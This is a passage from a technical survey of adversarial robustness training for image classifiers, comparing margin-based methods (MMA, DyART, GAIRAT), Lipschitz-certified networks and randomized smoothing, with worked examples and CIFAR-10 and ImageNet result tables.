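Suppose the linear example has a stored budget of 0.5 and d_max is 1. PGD finds the perturbation (−0.3, −0.4), where the score is still positive at 0.5, so the search continues between lengths of 0.5 and 1.05. Ten halvings shrink that interval to about 0.0005, and the stored budget becomes 0.600. If the search finds no error, MMA treats the margin as larger than the cap and drops the boundary term.

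The stored budgets are useful because the best direction can depend on the distance. When the decision boundary is curved, the most damaging perturbation of length 2 may point in a different direction from the shortest one that causes an error. Starting from the previous epoch's margin keeps PGD searching at about the right distance. If PGD still finds a bad direction, bisection can't correct it, and the estimated margin is too large.

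For CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues used ten PGD steps, each a quarter of the stored budget in size, and an initial L2 budget of 0.5. Bisection adds ten forward passes but no backward passes. If a forward pass takes a third as long as a forward and backward pass together, MMA needs at most about 15 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with 11 times for ten-step worst-case training. A different attack, such as DDN, can replace AN-PGD.

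### What the clean loss changes

Ding and colleagues added the clean loss because the boundary term alone made the loss very flat around each image, and PGD then had trouble finding δ*. Their L2 results on CIFAR-10 show how large the effect was. A network trained with d_max = 3 and no clean loss had 26.5% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.0 under PGD attacks run directly on it. Adding perturbations transferred from other networks reduced this to 15.0%. With the clean loss, robust accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9%. For a network trained with PGD at ε = 2.5, adding transferred perturbations changed robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

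Surprisingly, the clean loss lowered clean accuracy in this comparison, from 83.9% to 82.1%. Ding and colleagues explain that a steeper loss makes the training attack stronger, which shifts the emphasis towards robustness. They chose the one-third weight after trying three values in L∞ experiments on CIFAR-10 and kept it for all their other experiments, so a different weight may work better for L2 training.

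They argue that the gap between direct and transferred attacks probably doesn't come from gradient masking, because a gradient-free attack on the first 100 test images found no errors that PGD had missed on their L∞ networks. But the sample is small, and the transferred perturbations prove that PGD misses some errors inside the ball. PGD alone is therefore not enough to test an MMA network, especially since MMA later scored poorly against AutoAttack in L∞ tests.

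### How a fixed budget affects the margin

Ding and colleagues also use margins to explain what worst-case training does. They prove that when an update lowers the maximum of −s within a fixed perturbation budget ε, the guaranteed effect on the margin depends on whether ε is smaller or larger than the margin.

In the linear example at ε = 0.5, the lowest score in the ball is 0.5. The distance at which the score falls to 0.5 is a lower bound on the margin. An update that raises the lowest score also raises this bound, but the margin itself can still shrink. For example, weights of length 10 with a clean score of 5.6 would raise the lowest score to 0.6 but reduce the margin from 0.6 to 0.56. The margin can't fall below 0.5, because every score in the ball stays positive.

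At ε = 1, the lowest score is −2, and the distance at which the score falls to −2 is 1.0. This distance is only an upper bound on the margin, so raising it may not raise the margin. If an update shrank the weights to a length of 2.5 and the clean score to 1.2, the lowest score would rise to −1.3 and the upper bound to 1.28. The worst-case loss would fall from 2.13 to 1.54, but the margin would also fall, from 0.6 to 0.48. An update that lowers the worst-case loss is guaranteed to enlarge the margin only when ε equals the margin.

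For cross-entropy, the lower-bound result holds approximately when ε is no larger than the soft margin. This result is the theoretical argument for raising ε gradually during training. But it covers one example at a time, and a real update averages over a batch whose examples can move the boundary in different directions.

Xu and colleagues measured how often an update shrinks margins. They took two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training, and gave each a single update of L∞ worst-case training at 8/255 on a batch of CIFAR-10 images. They calculated how fast the boundary was moving relative to each correctly classified image. Of the images with margins below 8/255, 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other had the boundary move closer to them, even though the update used those same images.

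### MMA in L2 experiments

Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 random CIFAR-10 training images, estimating them after every epoch with 1,000-step DDN. They compared MMA at an L2 cap of 3.0 with PGD training at an L2 budget of 2.5. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 with PGD training, compared with 20.4% with MMA. PGD training had also pushed some margins beyond 2.5. They concluded that PGD training "gives up" on hard images, while MMA keeps enlarging their margins.

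This contrast is larger at ε = 2.5 than it would be at a normal budget. Misclassified images have a margin of zero, and the PGD network classified only 65.2% of clean test images correctly, compared with 82.1% for MMA, so much of the difference in small margins probably comes from clean accuracy. PGD training at ε = 1.0 has about the same clean accuracy as MMA, and MMA's advantage disappears in that comparison. On 1,000 test images, the lower quartile of the shortest perturbations found was 0.30 for that PGD network, 0.26 for MMA with a cap of 2.0 and 0.21 for MMA with a cap of 3.0.

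The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracies, in percent, under the combined direct and transferred attacks. The last column estimates the average margin by the average L2 length of the shortest perturbations that the Carlini–Wagner attack found. All the networks have the same architecture.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 | L2 1.5 | L2 2.0 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
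| PGD, ε = 0.5 | 89.1 | 65.6 | 33.2 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.80 |
| PGD, ε = 1.0 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 46.1 | 26.1 | 11.9 | 1.01 |
| PGD, ε = 1.5 | 75.8 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 33.7 | 20.1 | 1.11 |
| PGD, ε = 2.5 | 65.2 | 55.6 | 45.8 | 35.8 | 26.0 | 1.19 |
| MMA, d_max = 1.0 | 88.0 | 66.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 4.7 | 0.85 |
| MMA, d_max = 2.0 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 45.7 | 27.4 | 14.2 | 1.03 |
| MMA, d_max = 3.0 | 82.1 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 1.09 |

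MMA is much less sensitive to its cap than PGD training is to ε. Raising the cap from 1.0 to 3.0 lowers clean accuracy by 5.9 points. In PGD training, raising ε from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers it by about as much, and raising ε from 0.5 to 2.5 lowers it by 23.9 points. A cap that is too high does little harm because MMA never trains on an image beyond its current boundary.

MMA and PGD perform similarly when their clean accuracy is similar. MMA with a cap of 2.0 has clean accuracy one point higher than PGD at ε = 1.0. It is slightly less robust at test budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, and 1 to 2 points more robust at 1.5 and 2.0. A second MMA run with a different random seed differed from the first by up to 1.6 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Ding and colleagues also tested a majority vote of five PGD networks, trained at ε from 0.5 to 2.5. Its robust accuracy was within 0.5 points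 of MMA's at test budgets of 1.0 and above, but almost 3 points lower at 0.5. A single MMA network takes much less compute to train and run than five PGD networks.

MMA did better on MNIST. With an L2 cap of 4.0, it had 98.7% clean accuracy and 39.3% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 3.0. PGD training at ε = 2.0 had the same clean accuracy but only 14.2% robust accuracy at that budget. PGD training at ε = 3.0 matched MMA's robust accuracy there, but its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower and its robust accuracy at a budget of 1.0 was 3.9 points lower. Transferred attacks hardly changed MMA's MNIST results, which makes those results more trustworthy than the CIFAR-10 ones.

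### Estimating the margin without an attack

An older approach skips the search. Elsayed and colleagues estimated margins in 2018 by treating the network as linear at the clean image. As Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, describe it, the estimated distance to the boundary with class k is

R_k = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇_x z_y − ∇_x z_k‖,

and the loss is max(0, γ − R_k), combined over the wrong classes by taking their sum or maximum. The constant γ is the margin that the trainer wants. The estimate is negative for misclassified images, so they incur a loss above γ. For the linear example it gives the exact margin, 0.6, and with γ = 1 the loss is 0.4. On a deep network, it has the same weakness as the first step of DeepFool, because the boundary may be far from where the linear approximation puts it.

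The shortcut in its gradient causes a subtler problem. Elsayed and colleagues treated the denominator as a constant because differentiating it would require second derivatives. In the linear example, this changes the gradient of the margin with respect to w from (0.048, −0.036) to (0.12, 0.06). The new gradient is the old one plus a component along w, which is twice as long as the old gradient and only makes the weights larger. Most of the update therefore raises the logits without moving the boundary.

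### DyART: controlling how the boundary moves

Xu and colleagues use the full margin gradient in Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which aims to reduce the harmful boundary movement they had measured. Its loss is the clean cross-entropy plus λ times a cost h(R) on each margin R:

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold r₀ plays the same role as d_max. Each example's margin gradient has weight exp(−αR), which is largest for small margins, so if examples conflict, the update should favour those closest to the boundary. After one update of the ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the boundary had moved closer to 15.3% of the images with L∞ margins below 4/255, compared with 29.2% for worst-case training.

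To find the boundary, DyART uses a modified Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, which repeatedly projects onto a linear approximation of the boundary while staying close to the original image. The standard attack needs a separate gradient for each class at every step. DyART needs only one because, like MMA, it uses a soft boundary based on a smooth approximation to the maximum. DyART's approximation is closer, differing from the true maximum by at most 0.44 for ten classes, compared with 2.20 in MMA. DyART ignores images without a positive soft margin, so the network first needs several epochs of ordinary training.

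On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with DyART had 85.6% clean accuracy and 54.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Worst-case training gave 85.7% and 53.2%, and TRADES gave 82.9% and 54.3%. At 12/255, TRADES was ahead of DyART by 0.9 points. DyART's gain is modest, but unlike MART's, it was measured under AutoAttack.

Giving small margins more weight may explain little of that gain. With the main CIFAR-10 settings of α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the weights fall only from 1.00 at the boundary to 0.83 at the threshold. Xu and colleagues tried several values of α on a version of the network with a different normalisation. Moving from α = 8 to α = 0, which weights all margins below the threshold equally, lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50.0% to 49.7% and clean accuracy from 85.6% to 83.9%. So the weighting seems to help clean accuracy more than robustness.

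All of DyART's training experiments used L∞ margins, although the formula also works for L2. Xu and colleagues report that FAB found good nearest points for over 90% of correctly classified images in L2, compared with about 85% in L∞ with 100 steps, so the search may be easier in L2. However, the value of α doesn't carry over, because L2 margins are much larger numbers. With α = 3, an example with an L2 margin of 1.0 would get only 5% of the weight of an example on the boundary. Keeping the original range of weights up to an L2 threshold of 1.0 would require α ≈ 0.19.

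### Which parts of margin training matter?

Brooks and colleagues tried to find out by adding DyART's components to the linearised loss of Elsayed and colleagues. They trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives percentages for the most robust network of each type, judged by APGD-CE, the improved PGD attack in AutoAttack that maximises cross-entropy.

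| Training | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised margin | 87.4 | 14.3 | 0 |
| + ordinary training first | 86.4 | 27.6 | 0 |
| + ordinary training first and exponential cost, λ = 1000 | 83.6 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Linearised loss with FAB margins | 85.2 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Linearised loss with FAB margins and soft boundary | 85.3 | 25.7 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.8 | 33.5 | 33.2 |

Under APGD-CE, the linearised loss with an exponential cost is the best method by almost 16 points, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to almost zero. Brooks and colleagues still conclude that initial ordinary training and the exponential cost are very beneficial, but they base this on APGD-CE, the weaker attack. More likely, these changes made the cross-entropy gradient less useful to an attacker. The constant denominator could contribute, since it rewards large logits, and the cross-entropy gradient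 nearly vanishes when the correct class's logit is far above the others.

Their other conclusion, that an accurate margin gradient matters more than an accurate margin, fits the AutoAttack results better. But none of the listed variants combines the accurate search with the exponential cost, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect. DyART's clean accuracy was 16 points lower than that of ordinary training, and its robust accuracy was far below the 54.7% that Xu and colleagues reported. Brooks and colleagues used a smaller network and left out weight averaging, which may explain part of that gap.

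### Weighting examples by estimated margin

Another approach keeps the worst-case loss but gives more weight to examples with small margins. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) does this, arguing that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial example and that the many examples far from the boundary would otherwise overwhelm the important ones near it.

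GAIRAT estimates the distance to the boundary by counting the PGD steps κ, out of K, before the network makes a mistake. Its main weight function is

½ (1 + tanh(a + 5(1 − 2κ/K))),

where a is an adjustable offset. The program divides the weights by their sum over the batch. With a = 0, an example that the network misclassifies from the start gets a weight of almost 1, one that lasts for half the steps gets 0.5, and one that survives them all gets 0.00005. The linear example survives every step at ε = 0.5 because its margin is 0.6. GAIRAT would practically remove it from training, although it is only 0.1 away from being vulnerable.

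In the published results, a WideResNet-32-10 trained with GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 had 53.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.031, compared with 46.7% for worst-case training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) changed only the attack's loss, multiplying the logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.9%, but the change weakened the attack against worst-case training, whose measured accuracy rose to 52.6%. With 40 steps, five restarts and the more damaging scale for each network, GAIRAT had 43.3% accuracy and worst-case training had 46.1%.

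Multiplying all the logits by 10 never changes the network's answer, but it can change which perturbation the attack selects. In the third section's three-class example, cross-entropy was higher for a perturbation that causes no error than for one that does. After scaling, their losses are 0.91 and 2.13 respectively, so the attack selects the one that causes the error. This may be why scaling works so well against GAIRAT, if training with tiny weights leaves many predictions uncertain. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to gradient masking caused by the weights, and note that 200 small PGD steps had failed to reveal it.

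Xu and colleagues later tested GAIRAT with AutoAttack and measured 38.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, 15 points below worst-case training. They also tested MAIL, which weights each example by the gap between the network's outputs for the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. Doubling the model's weights in the linear example doubles this gap but doesn't change the margin, so the gap isn't a distance in input space. MAIL combined with TRADES had 50.1% robust accuracy, compared with 54.3% for TRADES alone.

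Weighting by margin isn't necessarily harmful, since DyART does it too. Below the threshold, however, DyART's largest weight is only about 1.2 times its smallest, while GAIRAT's weights can differ by a factor of 22,000. Anyone training for L2 robustness who tries such weights should keep their range narrow and repeat the PGD test with scaled logits, which takes one extra line of code.

### Is a larger average margin the right goal?

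Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of examples with margins above ε, so the average margin is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. For PGD training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.0, the area under the measured accuracies up to a budget of 2.5 is about 0.97, close to the average length of 1.01.

Because the margins are capped at d_max, the MMA objective maximises robust accuracy averaged evenly over all budgets from 0 to d_max, apart from its treatment of misclassified examples. This is a reasonable goal when the attacker's strength is unknown, which is when Ding and colleagues recommend MMA. A support vector machine, the classic margin method, instead maximises the smallest margin, which would let a few impossible images dominate the objective.

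The average margin can be misleading when the test budget is known. Suppose one network gives four images margins of 0.6 each, while another gives two of them margins of 0.1 and the other two 1.5. The second has the larger average, 0.8 compared with 0.6, but at a budget of 0.5 it withstands attacks on only half the images. Likewise, in the CIFAR-10 table, PGD training at ε = 2.5 has the largest average length, 1.19, but the lowest robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, 55.6%.

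A lower cap reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If d_max equals a test budget of 0.5, raising a margin from 0.1 to 0.4 improves the objective as much as raising one from 0.2 to 0.5, although only the second change protects the image at that budget. A cap this low also leaves no room for margins to be smaller on new images. Ding and colleagues' lowest L2 cap for CIFAR-10 was 1.0, which gave 66.2% and 66.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 in two runs, with clean accuracies of 88.0% and 88.9%. PGD training at ε = 0.5 gave 65.6% robust accuracy and 89.1% clean accuracy. MMA is therefore competitive at this budget, but not clearly better than a simpler method with a tuned ε.

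MMA isn't clearly better on its own criterion either. Averaged over clean accuracy and robust accuracy at five L2 budgets from 0.5 to 2.5, MMA with a cap of 3.0 scored 41.6% and PGD training at ε = 1.5 scored 41.8%. MMA's advantage is its clean accuracy, which was 6.3 points higher.

The same issue arises when choosing a checkpoint. Ding and colleagues kept the network with the largest average margin on 5,000 validation images. If the perturbation budget at test time is fixed, the network with the highest robust accuracy at that budget is a better choice, even after MMA training.

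## When the L2 margin must be proved

An input has a certified radius r if there is a proof that no perturbation of length up to r changes the network's answer. This radius can't exceed the true distance to the decision boundary, whereas the attack in MMA can overestimate that distance. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Wrong answers are excluded because a confidently wrong answer can also have a large certified radius, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

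Finding the exact distance is intractable for large networks, so practical methods construct classifiers with a provable margin. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists two leading approaches for the L2 norm: limiting how fast the logits can change, and classifying many noisy copies of the input.

### A limit on how fast the logits can change

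A network F that maps an input to a list of logits has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂ for all inputs x and x′.

Suppose a perturbation δ lowers the correct logit by a and raises a rival's by b. The definition requires a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The gap between the two logits shrinks by a + b, which is largest when a and b are equal, and then comes to √2·L‖δ‖. No shorter perturbation than the following can therefore change a correct answer:

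certified radius = (z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k) / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. In the linear example, the score of 3.0 can be split into logits of 1.5 and −1.5. A perturbation of length 1 along w then changes each logit by 2.5, so L = 2.5√2 ≈ 3.54. The certified radius is 3.0/(√2 × 3.54) = 0.6, which equals the exact margin. Logits of 3.0 and a constant 0 would give the same classifications, but L would be 5 and the certified radius only 0.42.

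Multiplying the constants of a deep network's layers gives an upper bound on L. A matrix's constant is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector. The product is usually far too large. For example, twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of 3,325, even if no input is stretched that much. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of only 0.012, while DeepFool needed a median perturbation of 0.97 to cause an error.

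A large logit gap doesn't help if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2 but misclassifies it after a perturbation of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

### Losses that widen the gap

Lipschitz-margin training adds √2·L·c to every wrong logit before computing the cross-entropy, where c is the radius to be certified. In the linear example with c = 0.5, this adds 2.5 to the wrong logit and reduces the gap from 3.0 to 0.5. The loss is then 0.474, the same as the worst-case loss at ε = 0.5.

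On a deep network, PGD finds a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while Lipschitz-margin training computes an upper bound if L is not an underestimate. Lipschitz-margin training needs no attack, and Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate L with about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. On the MNIST network, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. If c is too large, however, a constant answer minimises the loss, as in the collapse described in the second section.

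The method worked less well on a larger network. Compared with ordinary training with weight decay, it lowered the clean accuracy of a 16-layer wide ResNet on SVHN from 98.3% to 96.4% and raised its accuracy under a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack at an L2 budget of 0.5 from 21.0% to 55.1%. But the network's median certified radius was only about 0.03, so most of this apparent robustness remained unproved.

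Later losses enforce the margin more selectively. GloRo adds an extra class whose logit equals the runner-up's logit plus √2·L·ε, so a prediction is certified at ε exactly when the extra class does not have the highest logit. EMMA adjusts the offset for each example according to which rival class is close.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that a network with a small L lacks the capacity to give every example a large margin. Their loss subtracts an offset from the correct logit, then multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p_y)^β. With β = 2, for example, this factor is 1/4 at p_y = 0.5 and 1/400 at p_y = 0.95. The loss therefore gradually reduces the incentive to enlarge margins that are already large, whereas the cap d_max in MMA removes it abruptly. On ImageNet, the new loss raised certified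 accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 17.5% to 19.6% and clean accuracy from 48.8% to 49.3%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at that radius fell by half a percentage point.

### Layers that preserve length

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network. But a layer can satisfy this limit by shrinking its input, and ten layers that each halve the difference between two images reduce it to about a thousandth. This makes the logit gap tiny, and the certified radius is tiny too because it is still computed with L = 1. Orthogonal weight matrices prevent this shrinkage because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

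There are three ways to keep a weight matrix W orthogonal during training:

- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls it towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it.
- A formula can turn unrestricted parameters V into an orthogonal matrix. Lai and colleagues use W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. With V = (1, 1), this matrix maps (3, 4) to (−4, −3), which also has length 5.
- The optimiser can rotate W at each update, so that it never stops being orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) do this in *LipNeXt*, using a cheap approximation for small rotations and correcting the accumulated error once per epoch.

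Other parts of the network also need changes. The usual rectified units discard negative values, so LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels instead. It also replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, because a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. Standard transformers are harder to adapt because their attention layers, which combine image patches, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

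The table shows how much these networks have improved. All figures are percentages, and the radii are L2 distances of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network, and "Cayley" is an early orthogonal network from 2021. The generated images come from diffusion models.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cayley | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
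| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet, BRONet, generated images | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

LipNeXt's lead comes partly from size. Its best CIFAR-10 network has 512 million weights, while BRONet has 68 million, and its ImageNet network has two billion. The choice of radius also matters, as it does in adversarial training. Without generated training images, AOL, a 2022 network, certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255, more than LipNeXt, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on ImageNet for a radius of 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 41.0% and certified accuracy was 22.4%.

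### Classifying under noise

Randomized smoothing needs no special layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, classifies many such copies with an ordinary network, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the answer can't change within an L2 radius of

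R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

In the linear example, noise with σ = 0.5 gives the score a standard deviation of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The score of 3.0 is 1.2 standard deviations above zero, so p_A = 0.885 and R = 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, again the exact margin. Moving the input shifts all its noisy copies, and of all the classifiers with a given p_A, the one that loses the most votes is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to the shift. The proof computes the loss for this worst case, so R is exact for a linear classifier, and no larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. Earlier bounds, including one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018), gave smaller radii.

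Smoothing also ensures that Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability under noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the underlying network. More noise lowers this bound but makes the images harder to classify. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 length of about 14, far greater than any radius it can certify. The network therefore has to train on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without this training.

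Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A. They set p_B to one minus that bound. The resulting radius has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the guessed class, the procedure certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

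### SmoothAdv: attacking the average

Training on noisy images makes the network accurate under noise, but doesn't directly protect the smoothed classifier's weakest direction. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced SmoothAdv in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* to find and train on that direction. With η for the noise, its inner problem is

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of −log E[ p_y(x + δ + η) ],

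where E is the average over the noise.

The loss depends on whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging over noisy copies of the input. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.01 on another. Averaging the probabilities first gives a loss of 0.79, while averaging the two separate losses gives 2.36, mostly because of the copy that is already misclassified. An attack that maximizes the average of the losses can keep raising the loss on that copy without changing the majority answer. Cohen and colleagues had tried such an attack and found it ineffective.

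For each training image, SmoothAdv draws between one and eight noise samples and runs up to ten steps of PGD or DDN, using the gradient of the loss above. It then updates the weights on the perturbed image with the same noise samples added. The proof comes from the sampling procedure run after training, not from the attack, and it holds however the network was trained. Ordinary adversarial training of the underlying network gives noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it doesn't prepare the network for noise.

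Salman and colleagues chose the best network for each radius and raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. On ImageNet, they raised it from 49% to 56% at 0.5.

### MACER: enlarging the certified radius

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) leave out the attack in *MACER*. They split the certified error into wrong answers and correct answers with too small a radius, much as TRADES splits the robust error. Their loss for one example is

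−log p̄_y + λ · max(r_max − R, 0), with the second term only for correct answers.

Here p̄_y is the correct class's average probability over the noise samples, and R is the radius formula applied to such averages. MACER uses averages because a count of votes has no useful gradient. The cap r_max also keeps training stable, since the gradient of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as a probability approaches 1. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with σ = 0.25, the cap is 1.0. MACER is close to MMA, but uses a radius computed from noise instead of a margin found by an attack.

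The table compares the three ways of training a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

| Noise σ | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise only | 75 | 60 | 43 | 26 | 0 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 74 | 67 | 57 | 47 | 0 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 81 | 71 | 59 | 43 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Noise only | 65 | 54 | 41 | 32 | 23 |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 50 | 46 | 44 | 40 | 38 |
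| 0.5 | MACER | 66 | 60 | 53 | 46 | 38 |

MACER has higher clean accuracy and does better at small radii, while SmoothAdv matches or beats it at larger ones. SmoothAdv's clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 is low partly because Zhai and colleagues chose the published SmoothAdv network with the largest average certified radius. At σ = 0.25, training on the same graphics card took 1.3 hours with noise only, 62 hours with MACER and 83 hours with SmoothAdv. MACER ran for almost three times as many epochs as the others. When run for the same number of epochs, it was four times as fast as SmoothAdv and performed comparably.

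On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv and MACER both reached 43% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, with clean accuracies of 54% and 64%, respectively. LipNeXt reached 22.4% at the same radius with a much larger network.

### What a proof costs

The next table compares certified CIFAR-10 networks with attack-tested ones from earlier sections. "Passes" is the number of times the network must run to classify one image.

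| Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy within an L2 radius | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD training | no | 90.8 | 70.1 at 0.5, under PGD | 1 |
| ResNet-110, MACER | no | 81 | 59 at 0.5, certified | 100 or more |
| LipNeXt | no | 85.0 | 43.3 at 0.42, certified | 1 |
| PreActResNet-18, HAT | yes | 90.6 | 76.1 at 0.5, under AutoAttack | 1 |
| LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 55.8 at 0.42, certified | 1 |

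Without extra images, the certified networks have 6 to 10 points less clean accuracy than the PGD network. With extra images, LipNeXt loses no clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy is 20 points below HAT's accuracy under attack, even at a smaller radius. The loss of clean accuracy is larger on ImageNet. At a radius of 3.0, a smoothed ResNet-50 trained with SmoothAdv had 40% clean accuracy and 20% certified accuracy, while MadryLab's ResNet-50 had 57.9% clean accuracy and 35.1% accuracy under PGD.

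A Lipschitz network computes its certificate from the logits it has already produced, so certification adds almost nothing to the running time. Smoothing is much slower because it relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that rate, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to predict the sampling result.

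Predicting without a certificate takes less computation. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions by perturbing an image until the vote is nearly tied, even within its certified radius. An application that can't tolerate abstentions therefore needs a larger safety margin than R.

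### Bounds from opposite sides

For any one network and budget,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof may be too weak, just as an image that survives an attack may still be vulnerable. A better proof can only raise the lower figure, and a better attack can only reduce the upper one. (For smoothing, the lower bound also carries its small probability of error.)

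LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% and HAT's 76.1% under attack wouldn't show that HAT's network is more robust even if the radii were equal, because LipNeXt's true accuracy could be higher than 55.8% and HAT's could be lower than 76.1%. Attacking LipNeXt as well would show how much of the difference comes from measuring it by proof rather than by attack. One network is certain to be more robust than another only if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack. Salman and colleagues' networks met this condition on CIFAR-10, where their certified accuracies were higher than the accuracies of Cohen and colleagues' networks under attack.

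The inequality can also reveal faulty certificates. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration by Tobler and colleagues, who exploited flaws in GloRo's published code. The program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the program had left uncertified. Such errors commonly come from power iteration, the usual way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early understates L and inflates every radius. The final certificate should use a method that bounds L from above, and running an attack inside the certified radii is an easy way to check the code.

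## Controlling overfitting, data and model size

Generated training images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12 points at an L2 radius of 108/255, without a new loss. In adversarial training, the length of training, the amount of data and the size of the network can also each change robust accuracy by more than switching from worst-case training to TRADES does.

### Robust overfitting

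During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks, typically soon after the first learning-rate cut, and then falls, while the loss on the perturbed training images keeps dropping. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets, under both L2 and L∞ perturbations. In ordinary training, by contrast, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, however long training lasts.

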